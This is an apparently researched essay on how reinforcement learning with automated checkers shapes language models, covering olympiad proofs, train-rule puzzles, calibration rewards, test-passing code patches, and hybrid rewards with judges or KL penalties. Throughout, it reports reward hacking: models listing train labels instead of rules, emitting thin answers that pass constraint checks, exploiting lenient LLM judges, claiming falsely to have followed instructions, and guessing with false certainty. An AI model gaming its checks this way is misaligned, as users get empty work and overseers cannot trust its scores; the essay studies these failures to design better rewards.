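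The best models were mostly bad at proofs in 2025, but that no longer seems true. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), expert annotators graded full solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and every model tested struggled. Enterprise DNA reports that MathArena, an evaluation platform run by ETH Zurich, gave GPT-5.4 95.24% on the 2026 olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. Three AI models did the grading in 2026, so the two years aren't strictly comparable, but I would be surprised if lenient grading explained most of the change.

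It is also impossible to tell from those scores alone which rewards produced them. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts assessed the proofs. The model had been trained with a reward that graded the proof itself, and it searched through many candidate proofs to get these results. Its success is evidence that developers can train for sound proofs when they score them, but it provides little evidence about the effects of answer matching.

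### A list in place of a rule

When the task is to find a general rule, a checker that looks only at particular cases can fail to test whether the model found one. Helff and colleagues tested this with puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of several trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and must give a minimal rule that captures the pattern. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "A train goes east if it has a red car." Some models instead answer, in effect, "train0 goes east, train1 goes west."

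A checker that applies the answer to the listed trains and compares the labels will accept both. Helff and colleagues call this kind of check extensional verification. Some of the lists are harder to spot because the model writes them as a rule whose conditions name individual cars. For example, a train goes east if it has car0_1 or one of several other named cars.

Their test for telling a rule from a list works like this:

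1. The model answers the puzzle once.
2. A program checks the answer against the original trains.
3. The program renames every train and car, so that train0 might become t1, but keeps the colours and other attributes.
4. It checks the same answer against the renamed trains.

A rule about red cars still works after the trains are renamed, but a list of train names fails because no train is called train0 any more. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. The method needs only the model's output, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

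They gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B and 7B | 0 | 2% and 0% |
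| Ministral 3, three sizes | 0 | 2% to 7% |
| GPT-5 chat, GPT-4.5 and three GPT-4 models | 0 | 0% to 14% |

GPT-5 Nano took no shortcuts on the easiest puzzles but took them on 184 of the 250 hardest. GPT-5 Mini listed labels more often when it had more time to think, but it also found many more real rules.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Every model that took shortcuts was trained this way, though for the GPT models this is presumed, because OpenAI hasn't described their training. RLVR doesn't always produce shortcuts, since both OLMo 3 models had it and took none. OLMo 3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13. That fits the idea that longer optimisation leads to shortcuts, though 13 cases from one pair of models is weak evidence.

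Their training experiment is much more convincing. They trained one 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoint twice, for about 500 steps each time, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. With the ordinary checker, the scores on original and renamed trains rose together until about step 250. Then the score on the renamed trains levelled off while the score on the originals kept climbing, and the final gap was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. When the reward came from the renamed trains, almost no gap appeared. Each checker was used in only one run, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the difference in the checker is the obvious explanation for it.

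Renaming is an easy repair because it doesn't require a judge, but it is still a partial check. A model could identify each eastbound train by its full description, such as "two short cars, the second one green", and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would pass the check after any renaming, even though it is still a list. Testing the rule on trains that the model hasn't seen, or limiting the rule's length, would make this harder.

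### Guessing and "I don't know"

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess scores 0.1 on average. "I don't know" matches no answer key, so it scores 0. A model trained on this reward does better by guessing, however small its chance of being right, and sounding certain doesn't lower its score.

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that confidence counts. The model gives an answer and a number q between 0 and 1 for how likely it thinks the answer is to be right. The reward is

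```
reward = correct − (q − correct)²
```

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The part after the minus sign is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it then comes to p².

| True chance of being right | Right-or-wrong reward | New reward, claiming 100% | New reward, honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
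| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Damani and colleagues prove that among answers given with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right earns the most on average. A model can avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it, but this earns only 0.

By the same arithmetic, an honest 10% guess earns 0.01, still more than "I don't know" earns. So this reward teaches the model to label a guess as a guess rather than decline to answer, and the label helps only if somebody reads it.

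For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that doubt was often the right response. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The last two columns show averages over six other sets of questions.

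| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37 because the answers got better. On questions where they didn't, the error rose. The model seems to have claimed near-certainty almost every time. A model that claims 100% confidence in every answer and is right 63% of the time has a calibration error of exactly 0.37. With 53.9% accuracy, as on the other datasets, such a model would have an error of 0.46, which is also what Damani and colleagues found. Another of their measures shows that the trained model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating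 its right answers from its wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues asked this model for its confidence only when they tested it, so no reward had depended on the number. In that sense, the comparison favours the model that had practised stating its confidence. The unpractised model's answers still contained information about their reliability. A separate classifier, trained to predict which of them were right, reduced the calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but this required running a second model.

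The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. On mathematics problems, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 under the right-or-wrong reward to 0.10. Unscored confidence is the easiest omission in answer matching to fix, because the same answer key can be used to score both the answer and the confidence.

### Reasoning in two languages

When DeepSeek developed its R1 reasoning model in 2025, it first trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics and code, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. Neither reward depended on which language the model used.

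When DeepSeek trained R1 itself, it added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept it because people found the result easier to read. The drop might mean that switching languages helped the model reason, or only that the extra reward pulled training away from accuracy.

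The language-consistency reward is a partial verifier too, since fluent nonsense in English would earn the full reward. DeepSeek added it to the accuracy reward, which required the answer to be right. Mixing languages is a fault for a reader who wants to check the working, but makes no difference to one who wants only the value of an integral.

### Code that passes its tests

A software test, like the checker in the train puzzles, compares a program's output with the expected output on a fixed list of cases. A program could pass by storing the expected outputs, but people who review code that passed its tests mostly object to more ordinary faults.

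METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published two such reviews. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the project developers' own tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, or proposed changes to the code, including four that had passed the tests. They judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

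All four passing patches lacked adequate tests. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two were verbose, brittle or otherwise hard to maintain. One didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch usable, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers had needed for the tasks. Four patches are too few for a reliable rate, and METR's reviewers did not run the projects.

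The later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), improves on both points. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues where a patch succeeds if it passes automated tests. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues in three projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

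Maintainers sometimes disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. Even after this correction, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The result was similar when METR counted a patch as good enough if it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

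A failed test was much more reliable evidence about a patch than a passed one. METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one issue. In the notation introduced at the start, q_neg is close to 1 and q_pos is around one half, so these tests are a clear case of a one-sided check.

The maintainers rejected passing patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models, and most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches also passed without properly solving the problem.

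Some of these faults would be easy to correct. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR also expects that better prompting would help. But the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so the one-half figure may not hold for the models of late 2026.

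Both studies measure what a test omits, but not the effects of training on tests, because METR didn't compare any model before and after such training. A model might write poorly documented code because rewarding it for passing tests made its documentation worse, or because it had never learned to document code well.

In the 2025 study, documentation was inadequate in 89% of the patches that failed the tests and 75% of those that passed. The figures for formatting were 73% and 75%, and for other quality problems 64% and 50%. Passing seems to have had little to do with these qualities. If that held among a model's attempts at the same task, the covariance between passing and quality would be near zero, and rewarding the attempts that pass would leave quality roughly unchanged. But the study had only four passing patches, on different tasks, so this is only a reason to run the experiment.

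Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so a patch that solves the problem another way may fail. Adding more tests of that kind would make the check stricter, but it still wouldn't cover documentation or readability.

Some newer benchmarks grade code more as a maintainer would. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks that Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built with more than 20 open-source maintainers. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each patch is graded against weighted criteria and scores zero if it fails any that would block a merge. Cognition reports that even the most capable models did poorly on FrontierCode, and that it accepts far fewer bad patches than an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Each task took about 40 hours of work to prepare, so a training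 set of tens of thousands of such prompts would be very expensive.

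## Does adding a second score for overall quality solve the problem?

Adding a score for overall quality usually stops answers from getting much worse, but the model tends to learn fewer constraints. The result depends on how much more reward a good answer gets than an empty one that passes the same check, and on whether the quality grader can distinguish them.

### Three ways to combine the scores

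Three studies combine a constraint check with a broader score in different ways. Pyatkin and colleagues use a reward model for the broader score, while *IFDECORATOR* and Yoon and colleagues use LLM judges. Let V be the reward from the constraint checks.

```
Reward-model rule    r = V + 1      if V > 0 and the reward model's score > 7
(Pyatkin et al.)     r = V − 0.5    if V > 0 and the reward model's score ≤ 7
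                     r = V          if V ≤ 0

Strict rule          r = 1          if every check passes and the judge
(IFDecorator)                       finds the user's intent fulfilled
                     r = 0          otherwise

Judge bonus          r = V + 0.1    if V > 0 and the judge's rating > τ
(Yoon et al.)        r = V          otherwise
```

Pyatkin and colleagues chose the 7 in the reward-model rule because it was about the average score that their reward model gave over a large set of responses. It is not a mark out of ten. The threshold τ is likewise the judge's average rating on the training data. In the strict rule, the judge of intent, IntentCheck, receives the instruction without its strict constraints. It checks whether the response does what the user asked, makes sense, suits the type of request and is safe. A response that fails any of these checks is rejected.

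The earlier two-strategy example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Full answers pass the constraint check 20% of the time and thin ones 90% of the time. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and the second grader always recognises a thin answer.

| Rule | Expected reward, thin | Expected reward, full | Pass rate above which full answers earn more | Thin share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint check alone | 0.90 | 0.20 | 90% | 99% |
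| Reward-model rule | 0.45 | 0.40 | 22.5% | 15% |
| Strict rule | 0 | 0.20 | 0% | 1% |
| Judge bonus | 0.90 | 0.22 | 82% | 99% |

Thin answers pass 4.5 times as often, so a passing full answer must earn more than 4.5 times as much as a passing thin one to come out ahead. Under the reward-model rule it earns 2 against 0.5, only four times as much. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 0.6 would be enough. The judge bonus has no penalty, and a full answer earns 1.1 against 1. A bonus alone would have to exceed 3.5 to put full answers ahead. Penalizing thin answers is therefore much more effective than adding a small bonus to full ones.

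The reward-model rule still slightly favours thin answers, but the preference is small enough for the rule to be useful. If the model learned to pass the check with 23% of its full answers instead of 20%, the rule would favour full answers. Under this rule, a KL penalty that would have almost no effect with the check as the only reward would also keep the share of thin answers near its starting level of 10%.

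The correction weakens when a prompt has several constraints, because Pyatkin and colleagues add up the rewards for them. If two responses each meet five constraints worth 1 each, the thin one gets 4.5 and the full one gets 6. The full response's reward is then only 1.33 times the thin one's, compared with 4 times when there is one constraint.

Yoon and colleagues' averages imply that quality declines among failing responses. The three rules also don't directly prevent this decline, because they ignore the quality of a response that meets no constraint.

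### When no response passes everything

The strict rule gives the right preference in the example, but it can leave the model with nothing to learn from. At the start, 90% of responses are full and 20% of those pass, so each response has an 18% chance of a reward. About one group of eight in five has no rewarded response and so provides no training signal under GRPO. If full answers passed only 1% of the time, 93% of groups would have no rewarded response.

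*IFDECORATOR* deals with this by choosing which prompts to train on. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each candidate prompt, and the developers kept the prompt if one to four of them passed the checks. After five rounds of making prompts harder, they had 7,324 suitable prompts and 10,772 on which every response failed. They discarded the second group, some of which probably contained contradictory constraints. When they retrained the 7B model without this filter, its IFEval score was 79.11% instead of 83.73%.

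Filtering also deprives the model of practice on the hardest constraints. In the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, response quality fell most on those constraints, so some of the good results with the strict rule may come from avoiding them.

Another option is to average the two scores. If a passed constraint check and an accepted answer were each worth half a point, thin answers in the example would earn 0.45 on average and full ones 0.60. A good answer would earn something even when it broke the constraint, so training could continue when no answer passed both tests. But the model could also earn half the reward while ignoring difficult constraints.

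### Results with a reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues tried their rule on the same Tülu model that had lost a third of its AlpacaEval wins when they trained it on constraint checks alone.

| Tülu 3 8B model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (after DPO) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks with reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

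Adding the reward model prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, where the score fell by 2 points instead of 12. But the trained model gained only 5 points on IFEval and about 4.5 on IFBench, less than a quarter of the IFBench gain from training with the checks alone.

The two trained models in the table had different settings, so the difference in their constraint scores may not be due only to the added quality score. The mixed run lasted 1,100 steps and sampled eight responses per prompt, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues describe a typical run as 2,000 steps and normally sampled 16. In a separate experiment that compared GRPO with DPO, they also trained the same starting model on the checks alone and got 89.65 on IFEval but only 30.6 on IFBench, so a low IFBench score can occur without a reward model. They give no AlpacaEval score for that run, so we can't tell whether modest gains on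 constraints also go with modest losses of quality when the checks are the only reward.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues advised against adding a reward model's score to a verifiable reward. They based this on mathematics tasks, where matching the correct answer covers most of what the user wants and a reward model's preferences may add mainly noise. Their advice doesn't carry over to constraints on form, because a keyword check covers almost none of what the user wants.

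### Results with a judge of intent

*IFDECORATOR* reports that IntentCheck cut the Macro Hack Rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The paper gives these figures in its introduction without naming the models or training runs behind them. The higher figure can't be the peak for training on scripts alone, which was 65.74%. The two figures therefore don't measure how much strict judges in general reduce hacking.

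The direction of the effect is clearer in the comparison of training configurations, where runs that used IntentCheck had much lower hack rates. Hack rates were nearly as low with a 7-billion-parameter judge as with a 32-billion one, but the model trained with the smaller judge had a lower average score on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics, reading and code. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that average fell from 66.95 to 64.70 with the 7B judge and rose slightly to 67.18 with the 32B judge.

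Scores on broader tests of instruction following also improved overall. On FollowBench, the 7B model's average rose from 52.0% to 56.1%. Its score for instructions about format rose from 60.7% to 73.3%, but its score for instructions about content fell worryingly, from 57.6% to 48.8%. The 32B model improved in both categories. The 7B model's fall may be partly chance, because the content category is small and the scores vary a lot between levels of difficulty. But we would also expect this pattern if the intent check had stopped the obvious shortcuts without fully protecting the substance of the answer.

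The 7B model's score on WildBench, a test based on real user requests, rose from 18.3 to 30.7. But Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct graded this test and had also judged responses during training, so the trained model may have learned to score well with this judge as well as to write better answers.

### A small bonus with a large effect

Yoon and colleagues tested the judge bonus on two of their five model configurations. The judge was either the starting model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated the quality of the trained models' responses on IFBench. The last column below shows how many scores on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench rose above the starting model's.

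| Model trained | Judge | Constraints satisfied | Quality (1 to 10) | Broader scores improved, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Itself | 28.1% | 4.64 | 4 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.9% | 5.43 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Itself | 39.3% | 5.23 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.0% | 5.32 | 5 |

All four quality scores are well above 2.96, the average for the five configurations after training on checks alone. But the Tülu models satisfied barely more constraints than before any such training, when Pyatkin and colleagues measured 25.5%.

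This is the opposite of what the two-strategy example predicts, where a bonus of 0.1 barely changed the reward for a full answer. One reason for the difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight responses meet their constraints and the judge rates four of them above its average, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the bonus were ten times as large. When the checks give every response in a group the same score, what the model learns from that group depends only on the judge's ratings.

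The real training reward also gave partial credit. A full answer that met four of five constraints and was rated well by the judge scored 0.9, while a thin answer that met all five scored 1. That 0.1 gap is easier to overcome than the all-or-nothing gap in the example. The bonus also requires only one satisfied constraint, so a model can get it while neglecting the others. Yoon and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, but together they make the result less surprising.

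The high quality scores partly reflect how the team measured quality. The training judge and the later evaluator were different models, but they used the same prompt and criteria. The models improved most on the test that resembled their training. On the nine broader scores, the larger judge's advantage disappeared, and the Tülu model improved on only three, compared with two after training on the checks alone. CALIF, the team's alternative without a judge, did better than both judges on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B.

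### Judging the constraints that programs can't check

Instead of rating the whole answer, the second score can check constraints that are hard to program, such as a required tone. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used programs to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check all other constraints. Each gave 1 if the response met all the constraints it checked and 0 otherwise, and the reward was the average of the two scores.

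They trained the Tülu 3 model from before preference training and then repeated the training with parts of the reward removed.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs and LLM | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| LLM checks every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| LLM checks only the soft constraints | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Programs check only the hard constraints | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

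Multi-IF tests constraints over several turns of conversation, and CFBench covers many kinds of constraint, including soft ones. A model trained without the LLM check did worse on CFBench, as one would expect. The drop on IFEval, from 84.5 to 74.7, is more surprising because programs can verify all of IFEval's constraints.

Peng and colleagues suggest this happened because about 77.7% of the constraints in their training data were soft. Prompts averaged 6.2 constraints, so removing the LLM left the reward covering only about 1.4 per prompt. The model then had much less to learn from, and we can infer little from the result about what happens when programs cover all the constraints.

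Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts with up to five checkable constraints, using only programs to check the responses, and it scored 85.77 on IFEval. One team measured the starting model at 72.8 and the other at 68.4, so the two teams score the test slightly differently. Even so, training clearly doesn't require an LLM check to produce a high IFEval score when the data contain enough checkable constraints.

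The evidence on answer quality from *VERIF* is encouraging but incomplete. The Tülu model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, but the score of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 16.6 to 15.5. The Tülu model had a lot of room to improve because it hadn't yet had preference training. Peng and colleagues don't give AlpacaEval scores for training without the LLM check, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from that check.

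### Checklists and separate rewards for reasoning

An overall score leaves the judge to determine what a good answer needs, while a checklist, or rubric, specifies this for each prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) uses a language model to turn each instruction into a list of requirements, which judges and programs then score. AdvancedIF also trains models with rubrics, using a model fine-tuned to check the criteria. "Scatter scatter" fails on substance as well as style if the list for the sky prompt includes "explains why blue light scatters more than red", but it passes if the list contains only the word limit and the keyword.

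*IFDECORATOR* offers some evidence for asking a judge specific questions. Its judge normally used several questions to decide whether a response met each soft constraint. When the judge used a single question instead, the 7B model's IFEval score fell from 83.73% to 79.48%, and its general average fell from 67.18 to 64.03.

Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PARIF*, multiply the constraint score by a score for the answer. In the first of two training stages, the reward is

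```
r = fluent · correct · (1/m) Σ λ_i · check_i
```

"Fluent" is 1 if a judge finds no known reward-hacking pattern and 0 otherwise. "Correct" is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the response answers the original question, and m is the number of constraints. The weight λ_i falls from 1 to 0.7 as the model learns to meet constraint i, so harder constraints get more weight.

Multiplying by a graded score can still leave thin answers with a higher reward than full ones. In the two-strategy example, if "correct" were 0.8 for full answers and 0.2 for thin ones, thin answers would earn 0.18 and full answers 0.16 before applying λ. The fluency test could remove that advantage by setting the reward for an obvious shortcut to zero, but a model can learn to evade a pattern test that is part of its reward. *IFDECORATOR* avoids this risk with its separate log.

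The answer score didn't prevent a decline in mathematics either, because a judge can only protect the kinds of answer that the training prompts ask for. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME problems from 2024 fell from 74.3% to 68.4% in the first stage, which used no mathematics prompts. It returned to 74.5% after the second stage, which included them.

In the second stage, Mu and colleagues reward the reasoning and the final answer separately. They score the reasoning without a grader reading it, by multiplying the answer's reward by the average probability that the model assigns to the words of the answer after its reasoning. Reasoning earns the most when it leads the model confidently to an accepted answer, and nothing when the answer is rejected. A model could still be confident in a right answer that its reasoning does not justify, as with the miracle steps described earlier.

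Compared with rewarding only the outcome, this raised the AIME score from 71.25% to 74.50% but lowered the IFBench score from 40.48% to 39.12%. The average of the four test scores rose from 58.6 to 59.9. The paper lists the outcome-only average as 56.36, which doesn't match the four scores beside it and makes the gain look nearly three times as large.

### What developers use

Large developers have adopted hybrid rewards too. Zhipu AI's 2025 report on GLM-4.5 describes feedback for instruction following that combines fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2, also from 2025, combines programs with an LLM judge and adds a check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. An LLM judge could accept such a claim without verifying it, a risk that doesn't arise with a program that counts words.

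NVIDIA and T-Tech also combined constraint-checking programs with broader feedback in their 2026 systems. These choices show that several teams thought constraint checks were not enough on their own. They are weaker evidence that the second score solved the problem, because the models also differ in their data, size and other training.

### When the judge is wrong

The strict rule looked best in the two-strategy example because the judge never accepted a thin answer. If the judge accepted more than 22% of thin answers, they would again earn more reward than full ones. The judge that Goldstein and colleagues compared with human labels accepted 58% of the items people rejected. Those items were probably harder to judge than "Scatter scatter", but training will push a model towards the poor answers that its judge accepts.

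Some judges are much better than others. When Peng and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that doesn't reason at length before answering, the trained model's IFEval score fell from 84.5 to 76.9. They suspect that checking all the soft constraints at once requires step-by-step reasoning. Mu and colleagues found smaller differences, with a four-test average between 58.3 and 59.9 across three judges.

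An LLM is also a poor replacement for the programs. Peng and colleagues tested graders on pairs of responses in which one broke a constraint and the other didn't. For length, format and keywords, programs identified the better response in 60.6% of pairs and QwQ-32B in only 31.5%. For style and content, QwQ-32B managed 48.1% and programs 13.2%. (Pass/fail graders can give both responses the same verdict, so these rates can fall below half.)

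During training, rewards rose fastest when the LLM was the only grader, but the resulting model scored lower on IFEval than the one trained with both the LLM and the program. Peng and colleagues think the LLM may have been easier to exploit. Keeping the program in the reward limits this, because a response that exploits the LLM still has to meet the length limit.

The judge also makes training much slower. Peng and colleagues ran QwQ-32B on eight GPUs, and it took about 180 seconds to grade each batch of 512 responses, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. They then trained a 7B model to imitate QwQ-32B's verdicts. It needed one GPU and 120 seconds per batch, a twelfth of the GPU time, but the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 when QwQ-32B was the judge.

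## Can quality be protected without a second judge?

Developers can protect quality without a second judge, but so far only by giving up much of the gain on constraints. Stopping training early or raising the KL penalty protects quality mainly by limiting how much the model changes, so the model learns less overall. A newer method called CALIF did better in the one study that has tested it, keeping response quality at its starting level while retaining about two fifths of the usual gain in constraint satisfaction.

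### Early stopping

If quality falls gradually, a developer can stop training before it has fallen far, but it is hard to know when. Peng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 steps, tested it on IFEval, and stopped once more than five checkpoints had passed without an improvement. The best checkpoint usually came within the first 200 steps. This rule limits how long the model trains, but it relies on the constraint score, which can keep rising while answers get emptier, as in the two-strategy example.

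Wahi also argues, in general terms, that true quality can start to fall before the reward stops improving, so a stopping rule needs separate evidence of quality. In the training run by Goldstein and colleagues, for example, responses had become much shorter by the time the reward peaked.

*Tülu 3* used a somewhat better signal. For all three model sizes, the team kept a checkpoint from before the end of the run. It chose the 8B checkpoint partly by its MATH score, and an empty answer scores zero on MATH. But math scores are only a weak sign of whether other kinds of answer have gotten worse. The Tülu model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained on constraints got much worse at chat but lost very little on GSM8K.

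A judge could supply better evidence without being part of the reward, and it would have far fewer responses to rate. Yoon and colleagues sampled about three million responses during training in most of their runs, whereas rating 300 responses at each of 20 checkpoints would take only 6,000 verdicts. The model would also have little opportunity to learn to fool the judge, because it would never train on the judge's verdicts.

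*IFDECORATOR* argues that early stopping only trades instruction following against general ability and doesn't remove the cause of the hacking. This is right, because the reward still favours thin answers until training stops. Early stopping could still be worthwhile if models learn to satisfy constraints before they start to drop content. Yoon and colleagues report scores only for finished models, so their results don't show which happens first.

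### A stronger KL penalty

Two studies seem to disagree about the KL penalty. *IFDECORATOR* found high hack rates in runs that used the penalty but no judge of intent, and concludes that the penalty cannot effectively mitigate reward hacking. Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, β, in steps from 0 to 0.05 and found that quality recovered.

| Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench | Constraints satisfied | Quality (1 to 10) |
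|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22% | 3.98 |
| Constraint reward, β = 0.001 | 41.44% | 2.16 |
| Constraint reward, β = 0.05 | 23.00% | 3.98 |

The strength of the penalty probably explains most of the disagreement. *IFDECORATOR* gives a β of 0.005 for its comparison of training settings, a tenth of the value that restored quality in the table. If its hack-rate runs used the same β, the penalty may have been too weak. The two studies used different models, data and measures, so the values of β aren't strictly comparable. Still, both results fit a pattern in which a weak penalty doesn't prevent hacking and a strong one prevents nearly all learning. At β = 0.05, the model gained less than one point on constraints, compared with 19 at β = 0.001.

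Other runs show a similar trade-off. In the runs by Wei and colleagues, the penalty that protected mathematics performance also gave the smallest gains on constraints. The 70B model in *Tülu 3*, trained with a β of 0.7 and a very low learning rate, stayed close to its starting point and gained only 0.6 points on IFEval.

The penalty discourages any response that the starting model would rarely write, including good ones such as a full explanation with every emoji in place. Moving far from the starting model is not always harmful, either. In *Tülu 3*, runs that moved further usually had lower average scores, but in one set of runs the model that moved furthest scored highest.

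Whether the penalty helps depends on how unreliable the reward is. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. When a rule checked the format and the final answer, the penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. When a weak judge model graded correctness instead, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without the penalty but reached 55.5% with it.

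Ackermann and colleagues note that recent projects, including OLMo 3, have dropped the penalty when training with rule-based rewards. That makes sense for mathematics, where the rule covers most of what a user wants. But when the rule checks only form, dropping the penalty removes the only part of the objective that depends on the request.

They propose another restraint that needs no judge. Gradient regularization replaces the objective J, the expected reward, with

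```
J − γ · ‖∇J‖²
```

The second term is large when a small change to the model would change the reward a lot, and γ sets the term's weight. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often occur at such sharp peaks in the reward. On GSM8K, their method beat both the KL penalty and no penalty, reaching 56.2% accuracy for the 0.5B model under the rule-based reward.

They did not test the method on constraint checks, where it might not help. They warn that it could favour a bad solution if the reward around that solution is flat, which may be true of thin answers. A two-word response stays under a word limit however its wording changes, but a long explanation loses its whole reward if it leaves out one required emoji.

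### What the constraint reward leaves out

CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, adds information about the request to the reward. Yoon and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule. Let p(y | x, c) be the probability of response y, given request x and constraint c, in the distribution that one would like the model to have. Then

```
p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)
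```

The denominator is the same for every response, so the most probable response is the one that maximises

```
log p(c | y, x)  +  log p(y | x)
```

The first term is high when the response meets the constraint. A program can check this, and IF-RLVR rewards it. The second term, which IF-RLVR omits, is the likelihood of the response given the request alone. "Scatter scatter" maximizes the first term but scores terribly on the second, because it is a very improbable answer to a question about the sky.

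A KL penalty does not supply the missing term, because it compares the model with the reference policy's output for the request and constraint together. Yoon and colleagues also gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001.

They estimate the second term with the reference policy, averaging over the tokens of the response:

```
ℓ(y; x) = (1/|y|) Σ_t log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)
```

Here |y| is the number of tokens, and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before token t. Averaging keeps length alone from lowering a response's score. An average of −1.5 means a typical probability of about 22% per token. During IF-RLVR training of Qwen3-1.7B, the average fell from −1.50 to −5.91, or about 0.3% per token.

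Bayes' rule identifies the missing term, but it does not show that likely answers are good. The p in the formula is the desired distribution, while π_ref is a real model that makes mistakes. Averaging instead of summing also departs from the formula.

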